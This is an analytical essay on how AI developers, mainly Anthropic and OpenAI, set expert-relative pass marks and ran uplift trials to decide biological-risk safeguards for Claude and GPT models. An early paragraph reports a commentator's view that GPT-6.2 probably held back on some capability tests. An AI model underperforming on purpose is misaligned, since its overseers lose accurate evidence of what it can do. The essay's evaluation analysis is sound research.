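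The GPT-6 Astra card is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI first wrote that it had determined the model reached High, but in the detailed biology section it called the classification precautionary and said further laboratory studies of uplift might change it. More than a year after the ChatGPT Agent decision, OpenAI still thought experiments with people could change a classification based on written tests.

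For GPT-6.2, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that both models meet the High threshold, in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. The models did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the tests for High, so better scores cannot explain the firmer language. Among outside assessors, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the new Astra was weak at devising threats. Mowshowitz thinks the most likely explanation for the mixed results is that the model held back on some of the tests.

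## Which tests of Claude 4 used expert performance as the pass mark?

In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic published the pass marks, set relative to expert performance, for three tests of CBRN-3, the threshold that requires ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI's cards of that year gave no such marks. Opus 4 clearly reached the mark on one of these tests, but Anthropic discounted that test because an older model had reached the mark too. For a fourth test, aimed at the higher CBRN-4 threshold, Anthropic had only an estimate of how experts would do.

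Anthropic divides its tests into two kinds. A low score on a rule-out test is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and a high score on a rule-in test is evidence that the model has it. Most of the company's tests are rule-out tests, and the ones with expert pass marks make most sense as rule-out tests. Anthropic has to show that a model is safely below the threshold, so a low pass mark is the cautious choice, because a strong model can miss a very high mark and count as safe.

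### Virology: the average expert

The pass mark on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of select-all-that-apply questions from SecureBio, was the experts' average score of 22.1%. Opus 4 passed with 41.1%, nearly twice that. Anthropic showed this score in a chart in May 2025 and listed the figure in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* that September. Sonnet 4 scored 36%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* of October.

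Passing this test had no direct consequence. Anthropic called the test saturated because Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it had released under ASL-2, had also beaten the experts. Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 but still passed.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says that Claude went from below "world-class experts" on this test to comfortably above them within a year. That description makes the pass mark sound higher than it was, because the mark was the experts' average score. Opus 4 would still have passed at 31%, the mark OpenAI later adopted to represent a strong individual expert.

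### LAB-Bench: human level on every task

Anthropic used four multiple-choice tasks from LAB-Bench. ProtocolQA is about faulty laboratory protocols, SeqQA about DNA sequences, Cloning Scenarios about planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA, and FigQA about reading figures from biology papers. A model reached the threshold only if it performed at or above human level on all four.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4 reached or exceeded human level on three tasks but fell well short of it on FigQA. Sonnet 4 was close to human level on the same three tasks.

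Under this rule, a model's weakest skill decides the result. That would be reasonable if someone needed all four skills to do harm, but a beginner with a failed experiment could get help from a model that understands protocols but reads figures badly. Some of FigQA's difficulty may also have little to do with biology. When Anthropic let a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, crop images to the relevant part, its FigQA score rose from 58.8% to 77.1%. Anthropic provided no search or bioinformatics tools for the Claude 4 tests, although a real user might have both.

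Later figures also cast doubt on whether Opus 4 reached human level on three tasks. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* of August 2025 lists Opus 4 at 68% on ProtocolQA, while experts had scored about 79% on the multiple-choice version. The Haiku 4.5 card lists Sonnet 4 at 74% on the same test, although Anthropic had reported in May that Opus 4 was the better of the two. Anthropic may have changed the test conditions between reports, such as the number of worked examples it showed the models first. If the 68% is right, Opus 4 reached human level on two tasks at most.

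### The Deloitte questions: matching experts on 27 of 33

Staff with biosecurity experience at the consultancy Deloitte wrote 33 questions about biological weapons. In the summer of 2024, three groups answered them: novices with science or engineering degrees, intermediates with degrees in a relevant field, and experts with relevant PhDs. Outside experts marked the answers by hand, using a separate rubric for each question.

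To reach the threshold, a model had to match or exceed expert performance on more than 80% of the questions, which means at least 27. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each answered 17 better than the experts, "well below the threshold of concern". Sonnet 3.7 and an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each done so on 18.

Opus 4's score of 17 is about what one would expect from a model as good as the PhD specialists. Leaving ties aside, such a model would beat them on about half the questions, which is 16 or 17. Its chance of reaching the pass mark by beating them on 27 or more would be about one in 6,000, so a model had to be far better than the specialists to pass.

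Expert performance is a strange pass mark for CBRN-3, a threshold about beginners. Anthropic treated the model's answers as a stand-in for those of an "uplifted novice", a beginner with the model's help. If such a person can outdo PhDs on half of a set of questions about weapons, they have probably learned a great deal from the model. Anthropic also had novice scores from the same experiment, and could have matched the threshold's wording more closely by basing the mark on how far the model exceeded them.

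The count is also uncertain. Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable because people did the grading, and a grader who was stricter with the models than earlier graders had been with the experts would have lowered the models' scores. Even with perfect grading, chance could easily move the count by three questions either way, so the drop from 18 to 17 is not meaningful. It's also unclear whether Anthropic counted ties. The rule includes questions on which the model matched the experts, but Anthropic described the 17 as questions that the model answered better. If it left ties out, the published figure understates how close Opus 4 came to the pass mark.

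### Creative biology: an estimate instead of a baseline

SecureBio's creative biology questions cover the unusual knowledge needed to engineer harmless organisms in new ways. Anthropic used them as a weak substitute for testing whether a model could help develop new biological weapons, an ability that would be relevant to CBRN-4 and its ASL-4 safeguards.

No experts had yet taken the test, but SecureBio's own researchers expected them to score about 10%. Anthropic reported an average of 45% (±8 points) for Opus 4 and 37% for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 3.7 had scored 41%.

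Anthropic did not use the 10% as a pass mark, because it was unclear what score would indicate that a model was dangerous. Instead, it treated a score similar to Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence that a model was below the threshold. It also recognised that models could cross a threshold unnoticed through a series of small gains, the problem OpenAI raised about ChatGPT Agent.

Opus 4's score also depended on how Anthropic combined repeated answers. The model scored 81% when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average, since an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right. That is a fair reason, though an attacker who had some way to check answers would get better results from the model than its average score.

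### How the choice of rule decides the result

On all four tests, a different but defensible rule would have reversed Opus 4's result.

| Test | Anthropic's rule | Opus 4 | Result | Another possible rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | at least the average expert's 22.1% | 41.1% | reached | beat an average expert on 80% of questions | not reached |
| LAB-Bench | human level on all four tasks | three tasks | not reached | human level on most tasks | reached |
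| Deloitte questions | match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | not reached | beat experts on most questions | reached |
| Creative biology | clearly above Sonnet 3.7's 41% | 45% | not reached | above the 10% expected of experts | reached |

The LAB-Bench entry relies on Anthropic's account from May. The VCT entry requires a calculation, which assumes that Opus 4 has a 41.1% chance of answering any given question correctly and an average expert has a 22.1% chance, independently of each other. Under that assumption, Opus 4 is right and the expert wrong on 32% of the questions (0.411 × 0.779), the expert is right and Opus 4 wrong on 13% (0.589 × 0.221), and they tie on the remaining 55%, mostly because both are wrong.

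Opus 4 therefore beats the expert on 32% of the questions and matches or beats the expert on 87%. Under the rule for the Deloitte questions, it would pass VCT if ties counted and fail by a wide margin if they didn't. Deloitte's rubrics probably produced fewer ties than VCT's right-or-wrong marking, but Anthropic still needed to specify how it treated them.

An average is the easiest of these rules to interpret, but a model can meet it by doing very well on some questions and badly on others. A rule based on the share of questions passed guards against that. Requiring human-level performance on every task guards against it more strongly, but each added task makes the rule harder to meet. A model with an 80% chance of reaching human level on each of four unrelated tasks would reach it on all four only 41% of the time.

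Anthropic applied a less cautious rule to questions about weapons, the most relevant material, than to general virology. Its pass mark for general virology was the average expert's performance, while the weapons questions required near-total superiority over PhDs. Opus 4 scored more than four times what SecureBio expected of experts on a test for the higher threshold, yet the Deloitte result was reassuring about the lower one. The different rules easily explain these results, which are hard to reconcile if read as measurements of danger.

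### What beating the experts would trigger

OpenAI reported expert scores in its cards for o1, o3 and ChatGPT Agent but did not state what would follow if a model beat them. On the Gryphon test, o1 scored between the median expert and the consensus, and a reader could not tell whether OpenAI considered that a pass or a fail.

Readers of Anthropic's card can see that Opus 4 scored 17 against a pass mark of 27, and they can argue that 27 was too high. This transparency is an advantage, but a partial one, because Anthropic shares some of its thresholds and results for dangerous weapons only with outside testers.

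In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic also explained that passing a rule-out test does not establish that a model has crossed the risk threshold, and that the marks for individual tests are reference points for the people who decide on safeguards. Sonnet 4 beat the VCT mark by 14 points, and Anthropic still released it under ASL-2. Anthropic stated what counted as passing each test, but not how many passes, or which ones, would require ASL-3. OpenAI omitted the same kind of rule when it published its own thresholds in 2026.

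### Later models on the same tests

Anthropic continued to use some of these tests, and later cards supply exact scores that the May card had shown only in charts.

| Model | Released | Safeguards | VCT | ProtocolQA | Creative biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | ASL-2 | 36% | 74% | 37% |
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 | 41.1% | 68% | 45%, later 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | ASL-3 | 42.9% | 69% | 48% |
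| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | ASL-3 | 39.7% | chart only | 48% |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-2 | 32% | 69% | below Sonnet 4 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | ASL-3 | 47.7% | 90.7% | 52% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 | 48.3% | dropped | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 | 39.7% | dropped | below earlier models |

All eight models outscored the average virologist, including the two that Anthropic released under ASL-2. A pass mark of 38% would have separated the ASL-2 models from the ASL-3 ones, but that is easy to see in hindsight, and the gap between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

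Anthropic began to compare new models with older Claude models rather than with experts. It ran no trials with people for Sonnet 4.5, and gave the model ASL-3 safeguards because it performed much like Opus 4, which already had them. Anthropic kept Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2 because it scored no higher than Sonnet 4 on most of the tests for CBRN-3. This method is quick and fairly consistent, but it carries over any mistake in the original decision. For example, if Sonnet 4 should have had ASL-3 safeguards, its scores did not justify releasing Haiku 4.5 without them.

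Creative biology scores rose gradually, as Anthropic had warned, from Sonnet 3.7's 41% to 45%, 48%, 52% and finally 60%. Most of the steps were within the margin of error, but the total rise was 19 points. In May 2025, Anthropic looked for a score on a par with Sonnet 3.7's, but by September it was comparing scores with those of "previous Claude models", so the standard rose with each release.

By November, SecureBio had also tested biology PhDs on some of the creative biology questions. The PhDs scored 14%, close to SecureBio's earlier estimate, and Opus 4.5 scored almost four times as much. Anthropic listed the 14% under the heading "Threshold" in the Opus 4.5 card but still did not treat it as a pass mark.

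The LAB-Bench results show that a rule requiring a model to pass every task can miss large improvements. Opus 4.5 scored 90.7% on ProtocolQA, 85.2% on SeqQA and 75.8% on Cloning Scenarios, far above the August figures for Opus 4. It scored 69.2% on FigQA with the cropping tool, but Anthropic reported that this was still below human level. The result was therefore three tasks out of four, the same as in May.

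Anthropic left out the Deloitte questions for Sonnet 4.5, when it relied on automated tests. The questions needed marking by hand, which would not have fitted that approach. Anthropic listed them again for Opus 4.5 but published no result.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped tests that had become saturated during its work on Opus 4.5, including the Deloitte questions and LAB-Bench, although no Claude model had officially reached the pass mark on either. Anthropic kept VCT, which it had first called saturated nine months earlier, mainly to compare models with one another. There is a case for preferring VCT to LAB-Bench, since Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates it as substantially more informative and describes LAB-Bench as a broad check on whether AI is a useful research assistant. By Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported FigQA as a test of general ability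 and no longer as a test of biological risk.

### New tests, harder comparisons

Anthropic added more comparisons with experts, now aimed at CBRN-4. One, introduced with Opus 4.5, covers routine analysis of DNA and RNA data. On part of it, people with relevant PhDs scored 62.3% and Opus 4.5 scored 73.2%. Anthropic saw this as an early sign of growing ability in biology but did not think the modest lead meant the model would greatly speed up such work. Opus 4.6 then beat the experts on BioMysteryBench, another test of computational biology.

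By then, Anthropic regarded its automated tests for CBRN-4 as largely saturated and relied mainly on trials with people and on experts' judgement. In one trial, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Those with Claude scored about twice as high. Anthropic had decided in advance that it would be concerned only if the difference was significant and at least some participants fully succeeded. The judges did not broadly rate any plan as highly creative or likely to work. The trial tested whether Claude helped experts, so the pass mark was success at the task rather than an expert's score.

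The threshold itself also came to refer to experts. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, so it concentrates on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. An expert baseline suits that question better than it suited CBRN-3, because the baseline score comes from the kind of people the model might replace or speed up.

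In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic used to ask whether a model would significantly help someone create a new threat, and now asks whether it can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. He thinks the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and weakens the policy, and he rejects Anthropic's description of the change as a clarification.

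## Why did Claude Opus 4 get ASL-3 protections and Claude Sonnet 4 not?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not show that the model was safely below the CBRN-3 threshold. It released Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model, under ASL-2 because it believed it could show this. The two models did about equally well against most of the expert baselines. They differed in a trial with novices, on two long virology tasks and in the opinions of biosecurity specialists.

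### What Anthropic had to show

Anthropic's policy required it to show that a model was safe without stronger safeguards, and the tests on Opus 4 were inconclusive, so the model needed ASL-3 protections. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4, partly because a biosecurity expert who questioned Opus 4 for two days found it about as capable as a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

This burden of proof dates from October 2024. Until then, Anthropic had committed to tests specified in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company made the change because fixed tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold. The new rule left more to judgement. For Claude 4, one team tested the models and wrote a report, and a second team criticised the report before the final decision.

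Anthropic had also largely decided to give Opus 4 ASL-3 protections before the test results came in. After releasing Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2, it had decided that its next most advanced model would get them even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice in running them. The results therefore mattered more for Sonnet 4, which could go without the protections only if the evidence showed that it did not need them.

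### The trial with novices

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial. Anthropic hired participants, whom it described as novices, through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor and put them in groups of 8 to 10. They had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with extended thinking and research tools but without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

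| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Sonnet 3.7 had managed a ratio of 1.53 in an earlier round, after Deloitte regraded it with the updated rubric.

Anthropic had concluded from its analysis of possible attacks that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic wrote that the result was "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3.

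The trial's small size explains much of this. With a control average of 25%, a ratio of 2.8 means a score of 70%, only 7 points above the Opus 4 group's average. The ratio is even more sensitive to changes in the control group's average. If that average had been 22.5%, the ratio would have been 2.8, and in a group of nine, one person scoring about 22 points lower would make that difference.

Anthropic did not explain what the ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations among about nine participants, a rough 95% range for Opus 4's ratio is 1.8 to 3.6. If they are 95% margins on the averages, the range is 1.4 to 4.4. Either way, the chance that the true ratio was above 2.8 is roughly one in three for Opus 4 and at most 5% for Sonnet 4.

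A ratio just under the limit was also not enough, because the policy required a model to be *sufficiently far* below the threshold. The ratio had risen by a full point from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and was now only about a quarter of a point below the limit, which left little room for further progress.

Anthropic gave another reason for strictness, which is harder to follow. It regarded written planning as a much weaker proxy for a real attack, which also takes materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, but adopted a similar limit for plans anyway "to be conservative". The idea seems to be that a model can improve a written plan more easily than a real attack, so a limit suited to real attacks is strict when applied to plans. Anthropic did not publish the analysis behind the figure of 2.8 or say how far below it a model had to be, so readers know only that 1.70 was low enough and 2.53 was not.

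No group could have reached the upper mark, because five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%. Anthropic offered an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it would have required a score of 105%. With this control group, the trial could clear a model but could not have shown that one was dangerous by Anthropic's own standard.

Every participant also made critical failures, errors that would have stopped the plan from working, so an average of 63% does not mean that 63% of the plans, or any of them, would have succeeded. In a September 2025 account of the same trial, Anthropic added that people with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. This reduction is some reason for concern, because the policy assumes an attacker has up to a year to find and fix mistakes, while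 the participants had two days.

The Opus 4 group scored 21 points higher than the Sonnet 4 group. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, as the margin of error is 11 to 17 points, depending on how one reads the ± figures. But the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. The group's 42% score may therefore understate what a novice could do with the released Sonnet 4, which would make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the outcome.

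Even so, a trial of this kind was rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers by a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, credits Anthropic with one and the other six with none. (OpenAI had published its trial of GPT-4 the year before.)

### Two virology tasks

Anthropic also tested whether the models could work through long tasks by themselves. It developed two such tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, each about acquiring a different pathogen. In both, a model had to design the overall workflow and write laboratory protocols, and it succeeded only if it got every subtask right. A score below 50% counted towards ruling out CBRN-3, a score above 80% counted as a sign that the model had reached it, and a score in between meant that further evaluation was needed.

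| Task | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 (best of five attempts) | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 ("pass@5") | 0.635 | 0.72 |

Opus 4 exceeded the upper mark on the first task. Taken alone, this was evidence that the model had the dangerous capability, which is a stronger finding than a failure to rule it out. Anthropic said only that the two scores increased its level of concern.

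Both of Sonnet 4's scores were in the middle zone, too high to rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic correctly wrote that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", but its policy required it to rule the danger out. Anthropic could not do that with these scores, so it had to rely on other tests to clear the model.

Pass@5 normally means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, so the scores make both models look more reliable than they were. If all parts of the second task were equally hard and the attempts independent, 0.72 would correspond to a success rate of about 22% on a single attempt, and 0.635 to about 18%. Under those assumptions, the two models were close. Anthropic had preferred averages for the creative biology questions, but counting the best of several attempts is more cautious when the aim is to rule out a danger.

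Nearly all the improvement over Sonnet 3.7 came from the part of each task on designing molecular sequences, and little from the laboratory protocols. A novice who cannot get a protocol to work would therefore gain less than the total scores suggest. Anthropic did not report how human experts would score on either task.

Another SecureBio test measured whether the models could design DNA that would escape the checks synthesis companies run on orders. It did not distinguish between the models. Each passed some steps, but none completed the whole task.

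### What Deloitte's specialists found

Deloitte staff with extensive biosecurity experience spent three days questioning the models, including versions without refusal training. Anthropic asked for a detailed report on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm, but set no pass mark.

The specialists noted that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon. They saw some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm, and found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. Both models still made critical errors that would have prevented many attackers from succeeding. Several of Anthropic's outside testers said Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

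These opinions address the decision more directly than a test score does, because the specialists were asked about the safeguards themselves. But they are harder to check, because Anthropic published only a few sentences summarizing them. Outsiders cannot see which parts of the path worried the specialists or how much a novice would have gained. This evidence was also not independent of the rest, because Deloitte graded the uplift trial, helped to develop the virology tasks and wrote the 33 questions on biological weapons. If its staff had a mistaken idea of what makes an attack difficult, the same mistake could have affected all four pieces of evidence.

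### Which evidence moved the decision

| Evidence | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Expert baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 1.70 times control | 2.53 times control | no |
| Virology tasks | 0.55 and 0.635 | 0.83 and 0.72 | no |
| Deloitte red-teaming | no significant increase in harm | substantially increased risk in parts | no, experts as judges |
| Virology Capabilities Test | above the average expert | above the average expert | yes |
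| Deloitte questions | better than experts on 17 of 33 | better than experts on 17 of 33 | yes |
| LAB-Bench | near human level on three tasks | at or above human level on three tasks | yes |

Apart from Opus 4's lead on LAB-Bench, the expert baselines gave Anthropic almost no reason to treat the models differently. In its summary of what set Opus 4 apart, Anthropic cited the virus acquisition tasks, the red-teaming sessions, and the model's better use of tools and multi-step workflows. It gave the uplift trial as a further reason it could not rule out ASL-3.

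Experts were still important as graders of the novices' plans and judges of the models, but comparisons between a model's score and an expert's had little influence on the decision.

The evidence supports the decision on Opus 4 better than the one on Sonnet 4. Opus 4 was close to the limit in the trial and over the upper mark on one virology task, and specialists were worried about it. The evidence on Sonnet 4 was a trial of a probably weaker version of the model, two inconclusive virology scores and a favourable opinion from Deloitte. Anthropic wrote in its report on the new safeguards that Sonnet 4 "did not approach" the thresholds of concern, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.635 when the mark for ruling out danger was 0.5. The system card's wording, that the model "remained below" the thresholds, is more defensible.

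### A provisional decision

Anthropic called the move to ASL-3 precautionary and provisional. Its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard without being sure that a model needed it. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company's modelling suggested a novice might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu with Opus 4's help (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He said Anthropic was not claiming to know that Opus 4 was risky, but wanted to "bias towards caution" where it could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could.

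The two statements are compatible, but the first alone suggests that Anthropic had found a dangerous model, and the second alone suggests that it had found nothing in particular. The trial results fall between the two, since novices wrote much better plans with Opus 4 but all of the plans were flawed.

### Too cautious, or too loosely argued?

One could argue that Anthropic was too cautious, since no participant in the trial produced a plan free of critical failures, and none had to do laboratory work. In 2024 Anthropic had run a small pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which left little room for the model to help. Their success also gave some reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is as great a barrier as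 many suppose.

Epoch AI thinks the tests are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but it still considers Anthropic largely justified in activating ASL-3. This seems right, mainly because the protections had minor drawbacks compared with the harm they guard against. They blocked a narrow range of content, added only moderate computing costs, and could be withdrawn.

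Other critics thought Anthropic had not explained its decision. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), a LessWrong post, criticizes Anthropic's handling of Claude 4 mainly over Sonnet 4. Anthropic repeatedly said that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a model can be less capable than a possibly dangerous one and still be dangerous. Anthropic also published many results without saying which of them its conclusion depended on. Stein-Perlman called the pass marks for the uplift trial and the 33 weapons questions "absurd" as well. One commenter, who was otherwise inclined to defend high pass marks, could not see why one model should count as dangerous and the other not.

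"Absurd" fairly describes a mark of 125%, but it fits the mark of 2.8 less well, because Anthropic applied that mark more strictly than it had written it. The complaint about Sonnet 4 is stronger, and Anthropic could have answered it by stating how far below 2.8 a model had to score and why the middle-zone virology scores did not matter. Stein-Perlman also found a gap in how Anthropic used LAB-Bench. Anthropic had said for Sonnet 3.7 that the test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger, but it reported the test for Claude 4 without repeating this.

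In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely raised a different objection, that Anthropic had not fully met its 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. That commitment covered both capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching those thresholds. In May 2025 the policy contained the thresholds but not the detailed tests. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

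A commenter on Lovely's article asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had, and whether that distinction meant the company had technically kept its word. A drawback of precautionary wording is that a company can adopt the safeguards for a threshold without ever stating that a model has crossed it, leaving it unclear whether the company must now keep any other promise tied to that threshold.

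Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard about a week before the release to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its protections) than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic first had to meet it.

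### Whether Anthropic settled the question

Anthropic never announced that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it did not return the model to ASL-2. In September 2025 it still described the decision as precautionary. By then its competitors had taken similar positions. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a later post by Stein-Perlman, says that within about three months Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The companies then had to argue that their safeguards worked, because they could no longer argue that the models were too weak to be dangerous.

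*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's February announcement of its rewritten policy, described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

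A proper answer on whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections might have taken a year. By then, Anthropic had released several stronger models with the same protections, so the answer would no longer have affected any decision. However, Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, and it conceded that its own doubts made for a weak case.

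In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that ASL-3 was right for that model, but he thought Anthropic's process for deciding was breaking down and could not be relied on to choose the right protections for the next major model.

### From CBRN-3 to CB-1 and CB-2

The February 2026 policy replaced the thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the new wording with that of other companies. CB-1, for known kinds of weapons, keeps most of CBRN-3 but drops radiological and nuclear weapons and requires the weapon to have serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2, for novel weapons, replaced CBRN-4. It originally covered significant help to threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, in making weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

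Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic has treated CB-1 as provisionally crossed since Opus 4. Even with the new wording, Anthropic said in its April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. It also conceded that the CB-2 wording, read literally, already applied to Opus 4.7 and many other models, since they give significant help to people working on such weapons. It considered this reading too literal and said it would probably revise the text.

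It did so the following month. Under the revised CB-2, a model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With the model, the team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

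The revised threshold requires more help from the model, but the weapon now needs only the potential for harm comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas the earlier text required harm far beyond that. Mowshowitz called the revised threshold strictly harder to reach, which is true of the help required but not of the harm.

The rewrite also raised the question of whether old test results still applied. Anthropic did not run new evaluations on Opus 4.8, on the ground that it was no more capable than the company's Mythos model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, criticises that decision. Opus 4.8 had outperformed Mythos on two chemical and biological tests, and the threshold had changed in the meantime.

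Anthropic also changed what follows from crossing CB-1. It now plans to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and it recommends that every developer of advanced models make a strong argument that its users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument can rest on safeguards as well as on the limits of a model's abilities, so a company has less need to establish whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

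## Does matching experts on written tests show that a model could help a novice?

Getting from an expert-level score to the conclusion that a model could help a novice takes an argument with four premises:

1. The model answers questions as well as experts do.
2. The questions cover the steps at which novices fail.
3. A novice can draw the answers out of the model and recognise the right ones.
4. Novices fail mainly because they lack knowledge, and not because they lack manual skill or materials.

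If all four are true, a novice with the model has something close to an expert adviser for the parts of the work they could not otherwise do. A baseline tests only whether the model answers as well as experts. In 2025, the best models far outscored virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) but at best matched the median scientist on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. The rest of the argument is about people and laboratories, so a test that a model takes alone cannot confirm it.

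The premises can also be partly true. If novices lack both knowledge and manual skill, a model might still supply the knowledge. Both companies' thresholds concern significant or meaningful help, which need not guarantee success.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

If a model must be able to do a certain task to coach a novice through making a weapon, and the task is much easier than the coaching, then failing it is strong evidence that the model is safe, because the model could not coach well. Passing it shows only that the model meets one of many requirements.

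An example with invented numbers shows why failing an easy task is stronger evidence than passing it. An evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. The task is one that 98% of dangerous models would pass, but so would 60% of harmless ones. The chance that the model is dangerous drops to about 1% if it fails, but rises only to 29% if it passes.

Passing a test is strong evidence that a model is dangerous only if harmless models almost never pass, which requires a test about as hard as the real task. If 40% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones could pass, a pass would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 83%. But a failure would lower it only to 13%, so a test that can provide strong evidence of danger is usually poor at ruling it out.

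The LessWrong critique of OpenAI's tests of o1-preview applied this reasoning in 2024. OpenAI had said that o1-preview could not replace the hands-on skills a novice lacks. The company relied on three multiple-choice tests because it was still developing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The critic argued that a test could support OpenAI's claim only if the test was clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly failed it.

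| Test | Easier than helping a novice? | o1-preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | probably | 81% | experts with internet access, about 79% |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge test | hard to say, since the questions are secret | 69% | no expert score at the time |
| Cloning Scenarios | probably not | 39% | experts 60%, guessing 20% |

None of the three met both conditions. o1-preview clearly trailed experts only on Cloning Scenarios, and failing that test was the weakest evidence that a model couldn't help a beginner. The experts had specialised software that o1-preview lacked, and they typically needed 10 to 60 minutes for each question. Some threats don't involve this kind of work, so a model could fail the test and still be useful to a beginner. The critic also suspected that a score of 69% on the Gryphon test might already match experts, and OpenAI later put the median expert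 score at 57%.

The critic claimed only that the published results could not show whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of High, not that the model was dangerous. A score below the experts' would have been the best evidence that it was safe, but o1-preview had matched them.

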